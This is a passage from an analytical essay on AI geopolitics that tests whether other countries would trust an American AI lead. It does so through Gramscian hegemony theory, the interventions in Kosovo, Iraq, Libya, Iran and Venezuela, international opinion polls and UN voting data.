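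Critics often object that the approach is impossible to refute. Under it, a government that agrees with Washington is consenting, or coerced if it agrees under pressure, and a critic who wins a concession from Washington has been co-opted. Even Transformer's funding fits, since a foundation that pays for criticism of itself could be absorbing its opponents. The foundation could also simply tolerate criticism, and the theory provides no way to tell the difference.

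Randall Germain and Michael Kenny argued in *Engaging Gramsci* (1998) that Gramsci's notebooks are fragmentary and open to several readings, and that Cox's followers had settled too quickly on one. They also doubted that his ideas work outside a single country, because he wrote about a national society and the state that governs it, and the world has no such state. Mark Rupert replied that Gramsci also wrote about how international forces and national politics affect each other. That is true, but it does not answer the objection that there is no world state. For AI, part of the answer is that the American government can do some of what a world state would do by deciding who may buy chips, but only while it controls a supply that others cannot replace.

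The theory can be tested if its users say beforehand what they expect. The best place to start is Gramsci's remark about sacrifices, which implies that a leading group will make concessions only until they threaten its control. It would count against the theory if the United States voluntarily gave its allies a binding vote on chip exports, or if an American company let foreign governments block the release of a model. Consent would also look freer if countries with a cheap and equally good alternative kept choosing the American system after a public debate.

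Companies' willingness to lose money is also some evidence. In September 2025 Anthropic stopped selling to companies under Chinese ownership, and an executive told the Financial Times that this would cost it revenue in the low hundreds of millions of dollars. An account based purely on profit does not predict that. But the ban also made it harder for Chinese laboratories to copy Anthropic's models, so it was not purely a sacrifice. Amodei's call for outside evaluators and a slower industry is similarly hard to classify as sacrifice or self-interest. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) believes that Amodei is sincere but argues that all his proposals benefit Anthropic, which already does much of the testing he wants to impose on competitors. Karpf judges Amodei's worry by whether he would delay taking the company public, and concludes that he is not worried enough to do so.

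Gramsci's theory does not require anyone to lie, so defenders of these companies do not answer such criticism when they say, as they often do, that the companies' leaders are sincere. Suppose 100 analysts work on AI policy, and half of them believe in the race. Each year funders renew the grants of 90 percent of the believers and 60 percent of the doubters, perhaps only because the believers' work seems more urgent. After five years about 30 believers and four doubters remain, so 88 percent of the remaining analysts believe in the race, although nobody has changed their mind. The figures are invented, but they show how a field can come to favour its funders' interests while everyone in it is honest.

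The same person can also believe a forecast and profit from it. Aschenbrenner started an investment fund shortly after publishing *Situational Awareness*, and, according to the Transformer article, it now manages more than $1.5 billion, mostly in energy, chips and data centres. His investments suggest that he believes his own forecast, but they also give him a financial reason to want governments to act on it.

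None of this settles whether the companies are right about China. *China becomes a scapegoat for US data center backlash* (Capelouto, 2026) reports that industry allies now invoke China against critics of data centres as well, and that experts find it far-fetched that Beijing is driving this opposition. But it also cites Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, who told Congress that China is running several AI races at once and that the United States should respond, including with export controls.

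## Kosovo, Iraq and Libya: what other governments concluded

Foreign governments may cite American wars to justify policies they already wanted, as American companies have done with the race with China. Vladimir Putin has cited Kosovo, Iraq and Libya to defend his own conduct, and North Korea cites Libya to explain why it keeps nuclear weapons. If these are only excuses, they are poor evidence of how other states would react to an American lead in AI. But if the wars changed what governments believe, that is evidence against the premise that other states will trust the leader and accept its leadership.

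### Kuwait, where the coalition stopped

Defenders of American power can cite the 1991 Gulf War, which kept to its United Nations mandate. Iraq seized Kuwait in August 1990, and in November the Security Council authorized states to use "all necessary means" to drive it out. Twelve members voted in favour, Cuba and Yemen voted against, and China abstained. An American-led coalition freed Kuwait in February 1991 after about 100 hours of ground fighting. President George H. W. Bush then halted the advance, although little stood between his army and Baghdad. In *A World Transformed* (1998), Bush and his national security adviser, Brent Scowcroft, explained that overthrowing Saddam Hussein would have exceeded the mandate, broken up the coalition and left the United States occupying a hostile country.

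Most of that is prudence, but Bush and Scowcroft also wanted a precedent for how the world should answer aggression after the Cold War, and breaking the mandate would have undermined it. Bush had publicly encouraged Iraqis to remove Saddam, but when Shia and Kurdish Iraqis rebelled in March, American troops still in southern Iraq did not intervene, and Saddam's forces killed tens of thousands of them.

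The war still alarmed Chinese officers. They had watched precision weapons destroy an army equipped much like their own, and in 1993 China rewrote its military strategy to prepare for high-technology war. The coalition's good behaviour did not reassure them, because they were reacting to what American forces could do.

### Kosovo, 1999

Kosovo was a province of Serbia with a mostly Albanian population. In 1998 Serbian forces fighting Albanian rebels began burning villages and driving out civilians. The Security Council demanded a ceasefire, but Russia and China would not authorize force. NATO began bombing anyway on 24 March 1999. Britain argued that international law allows force to prevent a humanitarian catastrophe. The Clinton administration listed its reasons for acting but did not claim a general right to use force for that purpose. An international commission led by the South African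 judge Richard Goldstone later called the war illegal but legitimate.

Hours before the first strikes, Bill Clinton telephoned the Russian president, Boris Yeltsin. According to the White House's *Memorandum of Telephone Conversation* (1998), which has the wrong year in its heading, Clinton said that the Yugoslav president, Slobodan Milosevic, had massed 40,000 troops and nearly 300 tanks, had displaced 30,000 people since the previous Friday, and would create another Bosnia unless somebody stopped him. He also said that European governments were pleading for help. In a second call, recorded in another White House *Memorandum of Telephone Conversation* (1999), he called Kosovo one of the greatest tests for the Europe that he and Yeltsin had worked to achieve. Clinton made the same case in private as in public, which suggests that he believed it, though he was unlikely to tell Yeltsin about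 a less flattering motive.

Yeltsin replied that the Russian parliament had planned to ratify START II, a treaty to cut nuclear weapons, on 6 April, but would no longer do so. He said that his friendship with Clinton would never be the same, and that Russians would "from now have a bad attitude" towards America and NATO. He had some reason to exaggerate, because he was trying to stop the strikes. The public learned of this exchange only in 2018, when the Clinton library released its records of the two presidents' conversations. *The Clinton-Yeltsin Relationship in Their Own Words* (Savranskaya and Sarotte, 2018) explains that Sarotte had requested the records three years earlier.

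The Kosovo war may have taught Russia's leaders to distrust the United States, but it did not yet stop them from working with it. The State Department expected cooperation to continue, according to the Jamestown Foundation's *U.S. Says Cooperation with Russia Will Survive* (1999), and much of it did. In April, RFE/RL (1999) reported, Yeltsin assured Clinton that Russia would stay out of the fighting. His officials kept negotiating limits on conventional forces with NATO while it bombed Belgrade. In June, Russian troops rushed to occupy the airport in Pristina, Kosovo's capital, before NATO arrived, but Bershidsky notes that the presidents were soon talking about bear hugs. Russia's parliament ratified START II a year late. After 11 September 2001, Putin, who had succeeded Yeltsin, accepted American bases in Central Asia.

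The bombing lasted 78 days. The expulsions became much worse at first, and about 850,000 Albanians fled the province, most of them after the bombing began. Milosevic gave in that June, and nearly all the refugees returned within months. Human Rights Watch estimated that NATO's bombs killed about 500 civilians.

On the night of 7 May 1999, an American aircraft dropped five guided bombs on the Chinese embassy in Belgrade and killed three Chinese journalists. American officials said that the CIA had meant to hit a Yugoslav arms agency but had marked it in the wrong place on the map. Clinton apologized, the United States paid $4.5 million to the victims and their families and $28 million for the building, and the CIA dismissed one officer. China never accepted the explanation, and crowds stoned the American embassy in Beijing. No public evidence proves that the attack was deliberate, but even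 an accidental attack gives weaker states reason to fear a hegemon.

Chinese analysts spent the following months debating whether Deng Xiaoping had been right that "peace and development" were the main trend. David Finkelstein (2000) found that the leadership kept Deng's judgement but now expected the United States to intervene abroad more often. China also began a crash programme of advanced weapons, the 995 project, named after the month of the bombing. Rush Doshi puts the decisive change earlier. Drawing on Communist Party documents, he argues in *The Long Game* (2021) that the party came to see the United States as its main threat between 1989 and 1991, after the Tiananmen protests, the Gulf War and the Soviet collapse. If Doshi is right, the embassy bombing sped up a policy that China had already chosen.

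Governments other than Russia's and China's were more sympathetic to NATO. Two days into the war, Russia asked the Security Council to demand that NATO stop, and lost by 12 votes to 3. Brazil, Malaysia and Gabon were among the countries that voted with the NATO members.

Russia had tried to stop the war over Kosovo, but fifteen years later it cited the war as a precedent. Kosovo had declared independence in 2008, and the United States had recognized it. On 18 March 2014, two days after Crimea's referendum on joining Russia, Putin said in *Address by President of the Russian Federation* that Western governments had created the Kosovo precedent "with their own hands". He quoted the International Court of Justice's 2010 finding that international law contains no general ban on declarations of independence, and an American submission to the court that argued much the same.

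Putin left out the passage that matters most for Crimea, in which the court explained that some earlier declarations of independence had been unlawful because they were connected with an unlawful use of force. Russian soldiers without insignia had occupied the Crimean parliament before it called the referendum. In the speech, Putin said that Russian forces had never entered Crimea because they were already there under a treaty. A month later he admitted that they had stood behind the local militias.

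Barack Obama answered carelessly that Kosovo had held a referendum in cooperation with the United Nations before it left Serbia. B92's *Russia "astonished" by Obama's version of Kosovo UDI* (2014) points out that Kosovo's assembly had declared independence without one. It also notes that Russia cited the precedent while refusing to recognize Kosovo's independence. PONARS Eurasia quotes Samuel Charap, a Russia specialist who had just visited Moscow and had repeatedly heard Kosovo mentioned in defence of the intervention. He thought no state had been consistent about secession.

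But much of Putin's argument had nothing to do with Kosovo. He said that Crimea had always been an inseparable part of Russia in people's hearts, and that the Bolsheviks had wrongly given Ukraine large parts of Russia's historical south. The Jamestown Foundation's *Putin's Crimea Speech* (2014) described this as a claim that reached far beyond Crimea. Putin also promised that Russia did not want to divide Ukraine. When he invaded the rest of the country in February 2022, he again listed Belgrade, Iraq and Libya among his grievances.

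### Iraq, 2003

George H. W. Bush's restraint in 1991 had left Saddam Hussein in power, and the 2003 war that removed him had a much weaker mandate than the 1991 war. Saddam had used chemical weapons against Iran and Iraqi Kurds, and he had obstructed United Nations inspectors for years. In November 2002 all 15 members of the Security Council voted to give Iraq a "final opportunity" to disarm. The United States and Britain later argued that Iraq had wasted this opportunity, and that this revived the Council's 1990 authorization to use force over Kuwait.

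Most governments thought only the Council could decide this. Britain's attorney general, Peter Goldsmith, advised Tony Blair privately on 7 March 2003 that a second resolution would be the safest legal course. Ten days later he told Parliament that the war would be lawful without one.

The United States, Britain and Spain sought a second resolution, but they could count on only four of the nine votes they needed. In a leaked memo, the National Security Agency, which intercepts foreign communications, asked for British help in eavesdropping on undecided members. France threatened a veto, and Germany and Russia also opposed the draft. Some scholars call this opposition soft balancing. The sponsors withdrew the draft, and the invasion began on 20 March.

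The stated aim of the invasion was to disarm Iraq, which turned out to have almost no banned weapons. An American-led team searched the country for more than a year and concluded that Iraq had destroyed its chemical stockpile in 1991. Iraq Body Count, which compiles deaths from press reports and other records, had recorded more than 100,000 violent civilian deaths by the time American troops left in 2011.

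Advocates of the Iraq war had a better case than the missing weapons suggest. Saddam's government had murdered a great many Iraqis, and the Kurds in particular had reason to welcome its fall. French and German intelligence had also suspected that he was hiding something. A Senate committee blamed faulty analysis in 2004, though in 2008 its majority found that officials had also sounded more certain than the intelligence supported. Whether George W. Bush lied or was mistaken matters more for his reputation than for a government deciding whether to defer to Washington, because in either case the United States had overridden the Security Council on a question of fact and got the answer wrong.

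Governments adjusted faster than their publics. In May 2003 France, Germany and Russia voted for a resolution that recognized the United States and Britain as occupying powers and ended most sanctions on Iraq. North Korea, which had left the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in January, said in April that the war showed the need for a powerful deterrent.

Putin gave his best-known response to American power at the Munich Security Conference, four years after the invasion of Iraq. *Speech and the Following Discussion at the Munich Conference on Security Policy* (Putin, 2007) describes a unipolar world as one with "one master, one sovereign" and says that it would destroy even the sovereign from within. Putin complained of an "almost uncontained hyper use of force". He argued that nobody could rely on international law for protection any longer, and that this encouraged countries to acquire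 weapons of mass destruction. Realists who did not admire Putin had already been making much the same argument.

Many of Putin's complaints in his Munich speech concerned Russia's position in Europe. He objected to American missile defences there, to NATO's enlargement, and to its refusal to ratify a treaty on conventional forces until Russian troops left Georgia and Moldova. Katz (2007) pointed out in *Policy Watch* that he had criticized European governments as well as Washington. According to PONARS Eurasia's *Tenth Anniversary of Putin's Munich Speech* (2017), Russian officials had said most of it before, and his assertive manner was mainly what struck the Western audience. Putin also said that the United States lacked the resources to run the world, and he looked forward to Brazil, Russia, India and China turning their growing wealth into political influence. He may have spoken so boldly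 because the war in Iraq had made the United States look weak.

Putin told the same audience that only the United Nations could legitimize the use of force. Eighteen months later, Russia sent its army deep into Georgia without asking the Security Council. Georgia had shelled the breakaway region of South Ossetia first, but Russia still lacked the authorization Putin had demanded of others. PONARS Eurasia's *Moscow Downplays the Mixed Warnings From Munich* (2020) dates the collapse of trust to the Georgian war and blames Moscow.

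### Libya, 2011

Muammar Gaddafi had tried for decades to build nuclear weapons. In March 2003, as the invasion of Iraq began, his envoys told British intelligence that he was willing to discuss giving up the effort, and that December he publicly agreed to do so. The Bush administration credited the war in Iraq. Flynt Leverett, who had worked on the Middle East in Bush's White House, replied in 2004 that Libya had been negotiating an end to sanctions since the 1990s. Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer's *Unclear Physics* (2016) shows that the programme had achieved very little, so Gaddafi gave up only a distant prospect of a bomb. In return he got an end to his isolation, but no American guarantee against attack.

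A rebellion broke out in Libya in February 2011. By mid-March government forces were approaching Benghazi, the rebels' main city, and Gaddafi had promised to show no mercy to those who resisted. On 17 March the Security Council passed Resolution 1973, which authorized "all necessary measures" to protect civilians and ruled out a foreign occupation force. It passed by ten votes to none. The United Nations' *Security Council Approves 'No-Fly Zone' over Libya* (2011) records why the other five members abstained.

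| Country | Its stated reason for abstaining |
|---|---|
| Brazil | The resolution went further than the no-fly zone the Arab League had requested, and might do civilians more harm than good |
| China | Nobody had answered its specific questions, and peaceful means came first; it did not veto because the Arab League and the African Union wanted action |
| Germany | Many people might die, and the war might last a long time and spread |
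| India | There was little reliable information and no certainty about who would enforce the measures |
| Russia | Nobody had said who would enforce the resolution, how, or within what limits |

The American ambassador, Susan Rice, told the Council that the purpose was to protect civilians and that Libyans should decide their own future. Lebanon, Nigeria and South Africa voted in favour. The British prime minister, David Cameron, put the case to the House of Commons four days later. The motion, printed in Hansard's *United Nations Security Council Resolution 1973* (2011), cited a demonstrable need, regional support and a clear legal basis. All three claims were reasonable on the day of the vote.

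Air strikes stopped the advance on Benghazi within days, but the campaign continued for seven months. In April Gaddafi accepted an African Union plan for a ceasefire, which the rebels rejected because it did not require him to leave. That same week Obama, Cameron and the French president, Nicolas Sarkozy, wrote in a joint article that their mandate was not to remove Gaddafi by force, but that NATO would keep up its operations as long as he was in power. France dropped weapons to the rebels. On 20 October NATO aircraft hit Gaddafi's convoy as he fled Sirte, and rebels caught and killed him. Robert Gates, Obama's defence secretary until July, later told the New York Times that officials had maintained a "fiction" that they were attacking only the regime's command and control.

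Liam Fox, Britain's defence secretary during the war, told the Foreign Affairs Committee that the campaign continued because attacks on civilians continued (*Oral evidence*, 2016). His argument has some basis, since Gaddafi's forces shelled the city of Misrata for weeks after Benghazi was safe. But it would let a mandate to protect people become a mandate to overthrow any government that might harm them later.

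The Foreign Affairs Committee rejected that defence. Its *3rd Report* (2016) concluded that the British government had failed to see that the threat to civilians was overstated, and that a limited intervention had drifted into an opportunistic policy of regime change. The evidence about Benghazi was less clear. Alison Pargeter, a Libya specialist, had told the committee that it was hard to establish what was happening in such chaos. The National's *The imperfect nature of the UK's Libya report* (2016) called the committee's work commendable but critically flawed. Scholars also disagree about the intervention's results, and nobody can test their claims directly. Alan Kuperman argued in 2013 that NATO had made the war about six times longer and at least seven times deadlier. Derek Chollet and Ben Fishman, who had both worked on Libya for Obama, replied that without the intervention the country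 might have ended up like Syria.

Within days of the first strikes on Libya, a North Korean foreign ministry official called Libya's disarmament deal "an invasion tactic to disarm the country", according to a press report quoted in National Review's *This is frightening* (2011). PRI (2011) noted that American officials had once recommended Libya to North Korea as a model. After a later nuclear test, the state news agency said that the fate of countries that gave up nuclear programs had proved North Korea far-sighted, according to TRANSCEND Media Service's *North Korea Cites 'Tragedy' of Countries That Give Up Nuclear Programs*.

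Bush wanted Gaddafi's weapons gone and kept his side of the bargain, and there is no sign that anyone in Washington in 2003 was disarming Gaddafi in order to overthrow him later. In 2011, a different president faced a rebellion that nobody had foreseen and could remove Gaddafi at little risk to American forces. The commitment problem can therefore arise without any deceit. That ought to worry a disarming government more than a trick would, because nobody could have detected the danger in 2003. Aschenbrenner's offer of non-interference to China would have the same weakness, even if it were sincere.

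Russia and China vetoed a Security Council resolution on Syria in October 2011, when Bashar al-Assad's forces were shooting protesters. The Russian ambassador, Vitaly Churkin, said that the Council could not consider Syria separately from the Libyan experience. India, Brazil and South Africa abstained. Supporters of a second draft in February 2012 made clear that it authorized no military action. India and South Africa voted for it, but Russia and China vetoed it again. Their votes suggest that India and South Africa had feared a repeat of Libya and were satisfied once the text excluded one. Russia had further reasons for its veto, including arms sales to Assad and a naval facility on the Syrian coast. It could still object that the draft sought regime change without military action, because it endorsed an Arab League plan for Assad to hand power to his deputy.

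### Iran and Venezuela, 2025 and 2026

The United States used force against Iran twice while negotiating with it. In June 2025 Israel attacked Iran two days before the next scheduled round of talks, and on 22 June American aircraft bombed three Iranian nuclear sites. The United States told the Security Council that it was acting in collective self-defence with Israel. Iran had more than 400 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 percent, close to weapons grade and far beyond ordinary civilian need. But Donald Trump's director of national intelligence had told Congress in March that Iran was not building a bomb. Iran responded to the attacks by suspending cooperation with international inspectors.

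On 28 February 2026, two days after another round of talks, the United States and Israel began a much larger campaign, which killed Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, on its first day. Trump urged Iranians to take over their government. Russia and China condemned the killing, and Spain refused to let American aircraft use its bases for the war. Less than six weeks after his speech at Davos, Mark Carney supported the aim of preventing Iran from getting a nuclear weapon.

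On 3 January 2026, American forces bombed targets around Caracas, seized the Venezuelan president, Nicolás Maduro, and flew him to New York to face drug charges. Neither the UN Security Council nor Congress had authorized the raid, which American officials described as law enforcement with military support. Sovereignty was harder to defend in Maduro's case, because vote tallies that the opposition published in 2024 indicated that he had lost that year's election heavily. But Trump left Maduro's vice president in charge instead of the opposition, and he spoke of running the country and sending in American oil companies. Russia, then nearly four years into its own invasion of Ukraine, called the raid armed aggression. Brazil, Mexico, Colombia, Chile, Uruguay and Spain rejected it in a joint statement, while Argentina's president welcomed it.

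North Korea tested missiles the next day, and Kim Jong Un cited recent world events as a reason for having a nuclear deterrent. The United States had attacked Iraq, Libya, Iran and Venezuela, none of which had nuclear weapons, and had not attacked North Korea since it acquired them. But it had not attacked North Korea in the half century before its first nuclear test either, partly because North Korean artillery could devastate Seoul.

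### Lesson or pretext?

A leader's speeches are weak evidence of whether he fears American intervention or is using it as an excuse, because he would say much the same thing in either case. Suppose an observer thinks there is a 50 percent chance that a leader's fear is sincere. If a fearful leader would cite Iraq and Libya 95 percent of the time and a cynical one 90 percent, hearing him cite them should raise the observer's estimate only to about 51 percent. Private remarks are better evidence, though Yeltsin's call shows that leaders bargain in private too.

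The timing often suggests that governments used the wars as a pretext for policies they already favoured. Russia's parliament claimed the Crimean port of Sevastopol in July 1993, before any of the three wars. Russia and China were protecting governments from outside pressure before the Libya war, vetoing resolutions on Myanmar in 2007 and Zimbabwe in 2008. Writing for the Council on Foreign Relations (2011), Scott Snyder pointed out that North Korea rejected the Libyan model and tested a nuclear bomb in 2006, when Gaddafi was still on good terms with the West. But he thought a deal with North Korea had remained possible until the air strikes on Libya. Dan Coats, then Trump's director of national intelligence, said in 2017 that the lesson of Libya for countries with nuclear weapons was never to give them up.

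Iran is a counterexample. In March 2011 Khamenei mocked Gaddafi for handing over his nuclear equipment, but four years later he approved the agreement that limited Iran's nuclear programme. Whatever he concluded from Libya, he was still willing to accept a deal, although he gave up far less than Gaddafi had.

Russian leaders disagreed in public over Libya in 2011. Dmitry Medvedev, then president, had ordered the abstention. Putin, then prime minister, compared the resolution to a medieval call for a crusade, and Medvedev rebuked him the same day. In May Medvedev joined the other G8 leaders in declaring that Gaddafi had to go, which makes it hard to argue that NATO had simply deceived Russia about its purpose. Several journalists have described Putin as obsessed with the video of Gaddafi's death. Their account is plausible but hard to check because it relies on unnamed insiders.

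Michael McFaul, the American ambassador in Moscow from 2012, doubts that the wars explain much about Russian policy. In a 2014 exchange with Mearsheimer, he argued that Russia cooperated with Obama for several years after Kosovo and Iraq, and that its policy hardened when large crowds protested against Putin in the winter of 2011–12. Charap took a different view in a 2013 article on Syria. He thought Moscow cared less about Assad than about stopping the UN Security Council from approving regime change, which might one day threaten Russia or its neighbours.

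The two accounts overlap. A ruler who fears a revolt at home has good reason to fear a foreign power that helps revolts succeed, and Libya was a recent example when the protests began in Moscow. Putin already wanted to stay in power, and he learned more from the Libyan war about a threat to his rule. This does not explain his claim to Crimea, which no American war had created, and citing Kosovo there looks much more like a pretext.

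Criticism is more credible from states, such as Brazil, that had no territory to seize and no ally to protect. Brazil voted with the NATO members over Kosovo in 1999 and abstained over Libya. In November 2011 it proposed "responsibility while protecting", a principle under which the Security Council would monitor the wars it authorized and hold the countries fighting them to their mandates. Brazil did not ask the Council to stop authorizing force. Western governments were unenthusiastic because they feared the idea would make military action slower and harder, and within about two years Brazil had largely stopped promoting it.

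## What surveys and UN votes show about trust in the United States

Leaders who cite American wars usually want something, so their speeches are poor evidence of whether they trust the United States. People answering a pollster have less reason to pretend. Since 2002 the Pew Research Center, an American polling organization, has asked people in dozens of countries whether their opinion of the United States is very or somewhat favourable, or somewhat or very unfavourable. The table shows the combined share who gave either favourable answer, using the results that accompany *Trump Gets Negative Reviews Internationally* (Wike, Silver and colleagues, 2026). A dash means Pew gives no figure for that year.

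| Favourable view of the US, % | 2002 | 2008 | 2009 | 2017 | 2021 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Britain | 75 | 53 | 69 | 50 | 64 | 50 | 41 |
| France | 63 | 42 | 74 | 46 | 65 | 36 | 27 |
| Germany | 61 | 31 | 64 | 35 | 59 | 33 | 27 |
| Japan | 72 | 50 | 60 | 57 | 71 | 55 | 50 |
| Indonesia | – | 37 | 63 | 48 | – | 48 | 29 |
| Kenya | 80 | – | 91 | 54 | – | 62 | 63 |
| Mexico | 64 | 47 | 68 | 29 | – | 29 | 40 |
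| Turkey | 30 | 12 | 15 | 18 | – | 25 | 13 |

Barack Obama replaced George W. Bush in 2009, followed by Donald Trump in 2017, Joe Biden in 2021 and Trump again in 2025. Opinion of the United States rose and fell with these changes in most of the countries, but not in Turkey, where it has been poor under every president.

### Acts and presidents

Opinion of the United States can change quickly when the country does something that people notice. Between the summer of 2002 and March 2003, as the invasion of Iraq approached, the share of people with a favourable view of the United States fell from 61 to 25 percent in Germany and from 63 to 31 percent in France. By May it had partly recovered in both countries. Opinion can also improve after the United States helps. In Japan the favourable share rose from 66 percent in 2010 to 86 percent in 2011, after American forces helped with relief following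 the earthquake and tsunami, and fell back to 72 percent in 2012.

The latest drop has several possible causes. Pew interviewed people in 36 countries between February and May 2026, and most or all of the interviews in each country took place after the war with Iran began. Views grew more negative in some countries as the war went on. But people were also unhappy with other US policies. In the median country, 20 percent approved of how Trump was handling Iran, 18 percent of his tariffs and 14 percent of his policy on Greenland.

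In Nigeria, the effect of American intervention on opinion of the United States depended on who benefited. Trump had threatened to intervene on behalf of the country's Christians, and American forces bombed Islamist militants there in December 2025. Between the 2025 and 2026 surveys, the share of Nigerian Muslims who viewed the United States favourably fell from 73 to 36 percent, while 82 percent of Christians still did. A national average would hide this split, and many Nigerians would agree with an American president who called the intervention benevolent.

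Pew also asks how much confidence people have in the American president "to do the right thing regarding world affairs". In Germany, 14 percent had confidence in Bush in 2008 and 93 percent in Obama a year later. Trump got 11 percent in 2017, Biden 78 percent in 2021, and Trump 16 percent in 2026. Germany is an extreme case of a common pattern. Pew Research Center (2021) found that across 12 countries surveyed in both 2020 and 2021, median confidence was 17 percent in Trump and 75 percent in Biden. Euronews (2021) reported that the median favourable view of the United States rose from 34 to 62 percent over the same period.

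The second pair of figures is more surprising, because the United States had mostly the same army, alliances and companies in both years. Pew Research Center's *In Trump’s second term, international views of U.S. are increasingly linked* reports the correlation between opinion of the U.S. president and opinion of the United States in 23 countries, where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 a perfect one. The median correlation rose from 0.34 in 2024, under Biden, to 0.55 in 2026, under Trump. Squaring these figures suggests that opinion of the president accounted for about 12 percent of the variation in opinion of the country in 2024 and about 30 percent in 2026. In Canada, the correlation rose from slightly below zero in 2024 to 0.67 in 2025.

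I think the next president could probably repair much of the damage, as Obama and Biden did, though the recovery under Biden did not last until he left office. By 2024, the share of French people with a favourable view of the United States was down to 46 percent. A country whose reputation depends this much on who is president can offer little to anyone who needs its promises to last beyond an election.

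### Liking a country and thinking it considers you

A favourable opinion is also a loose measure of trust. People may admire American universities or films and still expect the US government to ignore their interests. Pew tests benevolence better by asking how much the United States considers the interests of countries like the respondent's own when it makes international policy. In 2009, when Obama was new in office and popular, the answers to this question were quite different from the favourability ratings.

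| 2009, % | Favourable view of the US | US considers our interests a great deal or a fair amount |
|---|---|---|
| Kenya | 91 | 74 |
| South Korea | 78 | 35 |
| France | 74 | 34 |
| Britain | 69 | 42 |
| Germany | 64 | 54 |
| Spain | 58 | 20 |

In 14 surveys since 2002, no more than 35 percent of French people thought the United States considered their interests. Many people in allied countries have evidently liked the United States without believing that it gave their interests much weight. This fits the realist view of an alliance better than Kagan's, although allied governments might know of favours that their voters do not.

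Trust in the United States varies widely between countries. In 2026, a median of 32 percent of people across 36 countries thought the United States considered their interests. The share was 10 percent in France and 23 percent in Germany, where it had been 60 percent three years earlier. But it was 74 percent in the Philippines, the same as in 2002, and 68 percent in Kenya and Israel.

Pew has asked for fewer years whether the United States is a reliable partner. In Canada the share that called it reliable fell from 83 percent in 2022 to 35 percent in 2026, and in Sweden from 83 to 31 percent. The 2022 survey is a favorable starting point for Biden, because Pew conducted it just after Russia invaded Ukraine, when many Europeans were glad of American help. But the fall is still large if measured from 2021, when the figures were 68 percent in Canada and 62 percent in Sweden. In Hungary the share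 rose from 59 to 65 percent, though Pew had switched there from in-person to telephone interviews, which can change the answers.

### Compared with China

Kagan replied to people who disliked American power by asking whom they would prefer. Schulman, Silver and colleagues (2026) put something like his question to the public in *People in Many Countries Now View China More Positively Than the U.S*. Across 20 countries that Pew has surveyed every year since 2023, the median favourable view of the United States fell from 58 to 36 percent, while that of China rose from 32 to 46 percent. Xi Jinping now inspires more confidence than Trump, by 31 percent to 21. Favourable views of the United States fell by more than those of China rose, which supports the argument in the Council on Foreign Relations' *China now outranks the United States in global favorability* that American decline explains more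 of the reversal than Chinese success does.

The United States is still viewed more favourably than China in several of China's neighbours. In Japan, 50 percent view the United States favourably, compared with 11 percent for China, and the United States also leads in India, South Korea and the Philippines. All four countries have had territorial or maritime disputes with China. Waltz's remark that a distant hegemon is easier to accept than a close one would explain this, but not why Malaysia prefers China by 75 percent to 19 despite disputing part of the South China Sea with Beijing.

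People are also still more likely to say that the US government respects its people's personal freedoms (a median of 39 percent) than to say this of China's government (26 percent). But across 17 middle-income countries, a median of 75 percent say that the United States interferes in other countries' affairs, while 45 percent say that China does. So the public in these countries seems to judge a government's conduct at home separately from its conduct abroad, which Amodei and Anthropic mostly do not do.

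Gallup, another American polling company, covers more countries and asks whether people approve of how a country's leadership is doing its job. According to China Daily, a Chinese state newspaper, median approval of American leadership in Gallup's polls was highest in 2009, at 49 percent, and lowest in the first and last years of Trump's first term, at 30 percent. In surveys of more than 130 countries, Gallup found that approval of the United States fell from 39 percent in 2024 to 31 percent in 2025. Approval of China rose from 32 to 36 percent over the same period, though slightly more people disapproved of its leadership than approved.

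The Democracy Perception Index has the worst figures for the United States. Its sponsor, the Alliance of Democracies Foundation, was founded by the former NATO secretary general Anders Fogh Rasmussen and has no obvious wish to embarrass Washington. The polling firm Nira Data calculates each country's score by subtracting negative views from positive ones. ScienceBlog (2025) reported that the American score fell from +22 in 2024 to −5 in 2025. By the spring of 2026 it had fallen to −16, behind Russia at −11 and China at +7, according to Free Malaysia Today's *Global perceptions of US fall below Russia under Trump* (2026). *Global democracy perception of US collapses, behind Russia and China* (Aris, 2026) reports that the survey covered more than 94,000 people in 98 countries. Nira recruits them through apps and websites, so the sample misses people who are not online. Its score for China fell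 by seven points in the latest year, while Pew's figures for China improved. I would therefore rely on the direction of the American figures, on which the polls agree, and not on the exact ranking.

### What UN votes measure

Pew's 2026 survey did not include Russia, China or Iran, whose reactions to an American lead in AI may matter most. But nearly every government votes in the UN General Assembly, and the State Department has long published how often other countries vote with the United States. On resolutions that went to a vote, the average was about 50 percent in 1995, 18 percent in 2007, about 50 percent in 2011 and 31 percent in 2017.

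These percentages mix two things. The Assembly votes on different resolutions each year, so agreement can fall because it holds more votes on Israel, where the United States is usually outnumbered, even if no government has changed its mind. Michael Bailey, Anton Strezhnev and Erik Voeten addressed this problem in *Estimating Dynamic State Preferences from United Nations Voting Data* (2017). They placed every country on a single line, with country $i$ at position $\theta_{it}$ in year $t$. Its leaning on resolution $v$ is

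$$z_{itv} = \beta_v\,\theta_{it} + \varepsilon_{itv}$$

where $\beta_v$ measures how strongly the resolution divides countries along the line and $\varepsilon$ is random error. Each resolution has two thresholds. A country whose leaning falls below the lower one votes one way, a country above the upper one votes the other way, and a country in between abstains. A computer finds the positions and thresholds that best fit the actual votes. The distance between a country and the United States is then $|\theta_{it} - \theta_{US,t}|$.

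The method compares years by using resolutions that recur with the same content and holding their thresholds fixed. For example, the yearly resolution against the American embargo on Cuba passed by 191 votes to 2 in 2015, by 191 to 0 in 2016, when the Obama administration abstained, and by 191 to 2 in 2017 under Trump. Since the resolution had hardly changed, the American position must have changed.

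After the Cold War, the formerly communist countries of central Europe moved quickly towards the United States on this line and mostly stayed there. Russia moved the same way and then drifted back, while China changed much less. The United States stands near one end, far from most other countries. In *Resisting the Lonely Superpower* (2004), Voeten found that the gap between the United States and the rest of the world widened steadily from 1991 to 2001.

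Bill Clinton was president for most of that decade, and the United States was well liked. A State Department survey around 2000 found that 78 percent of Germans viewed it favourably. Agreement in UN votes and trust can therefore move in opposite directions. Britain, Canada and Japan vote against the Cuban embargo every year and still depend on the United States for their defence. A government may also vote with Washington because it fears losing aid, which happened to Yemen after its vote in 1990. Voting distance shrinks just as much when the United States changes its own position. In February 2025 it joined Russia and North Korea in voting against a resolution on Ukraine that most of its European allies supported, but this was not a sign that Russia had begun to trust the United States.

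### Does public opinion change what governments do?

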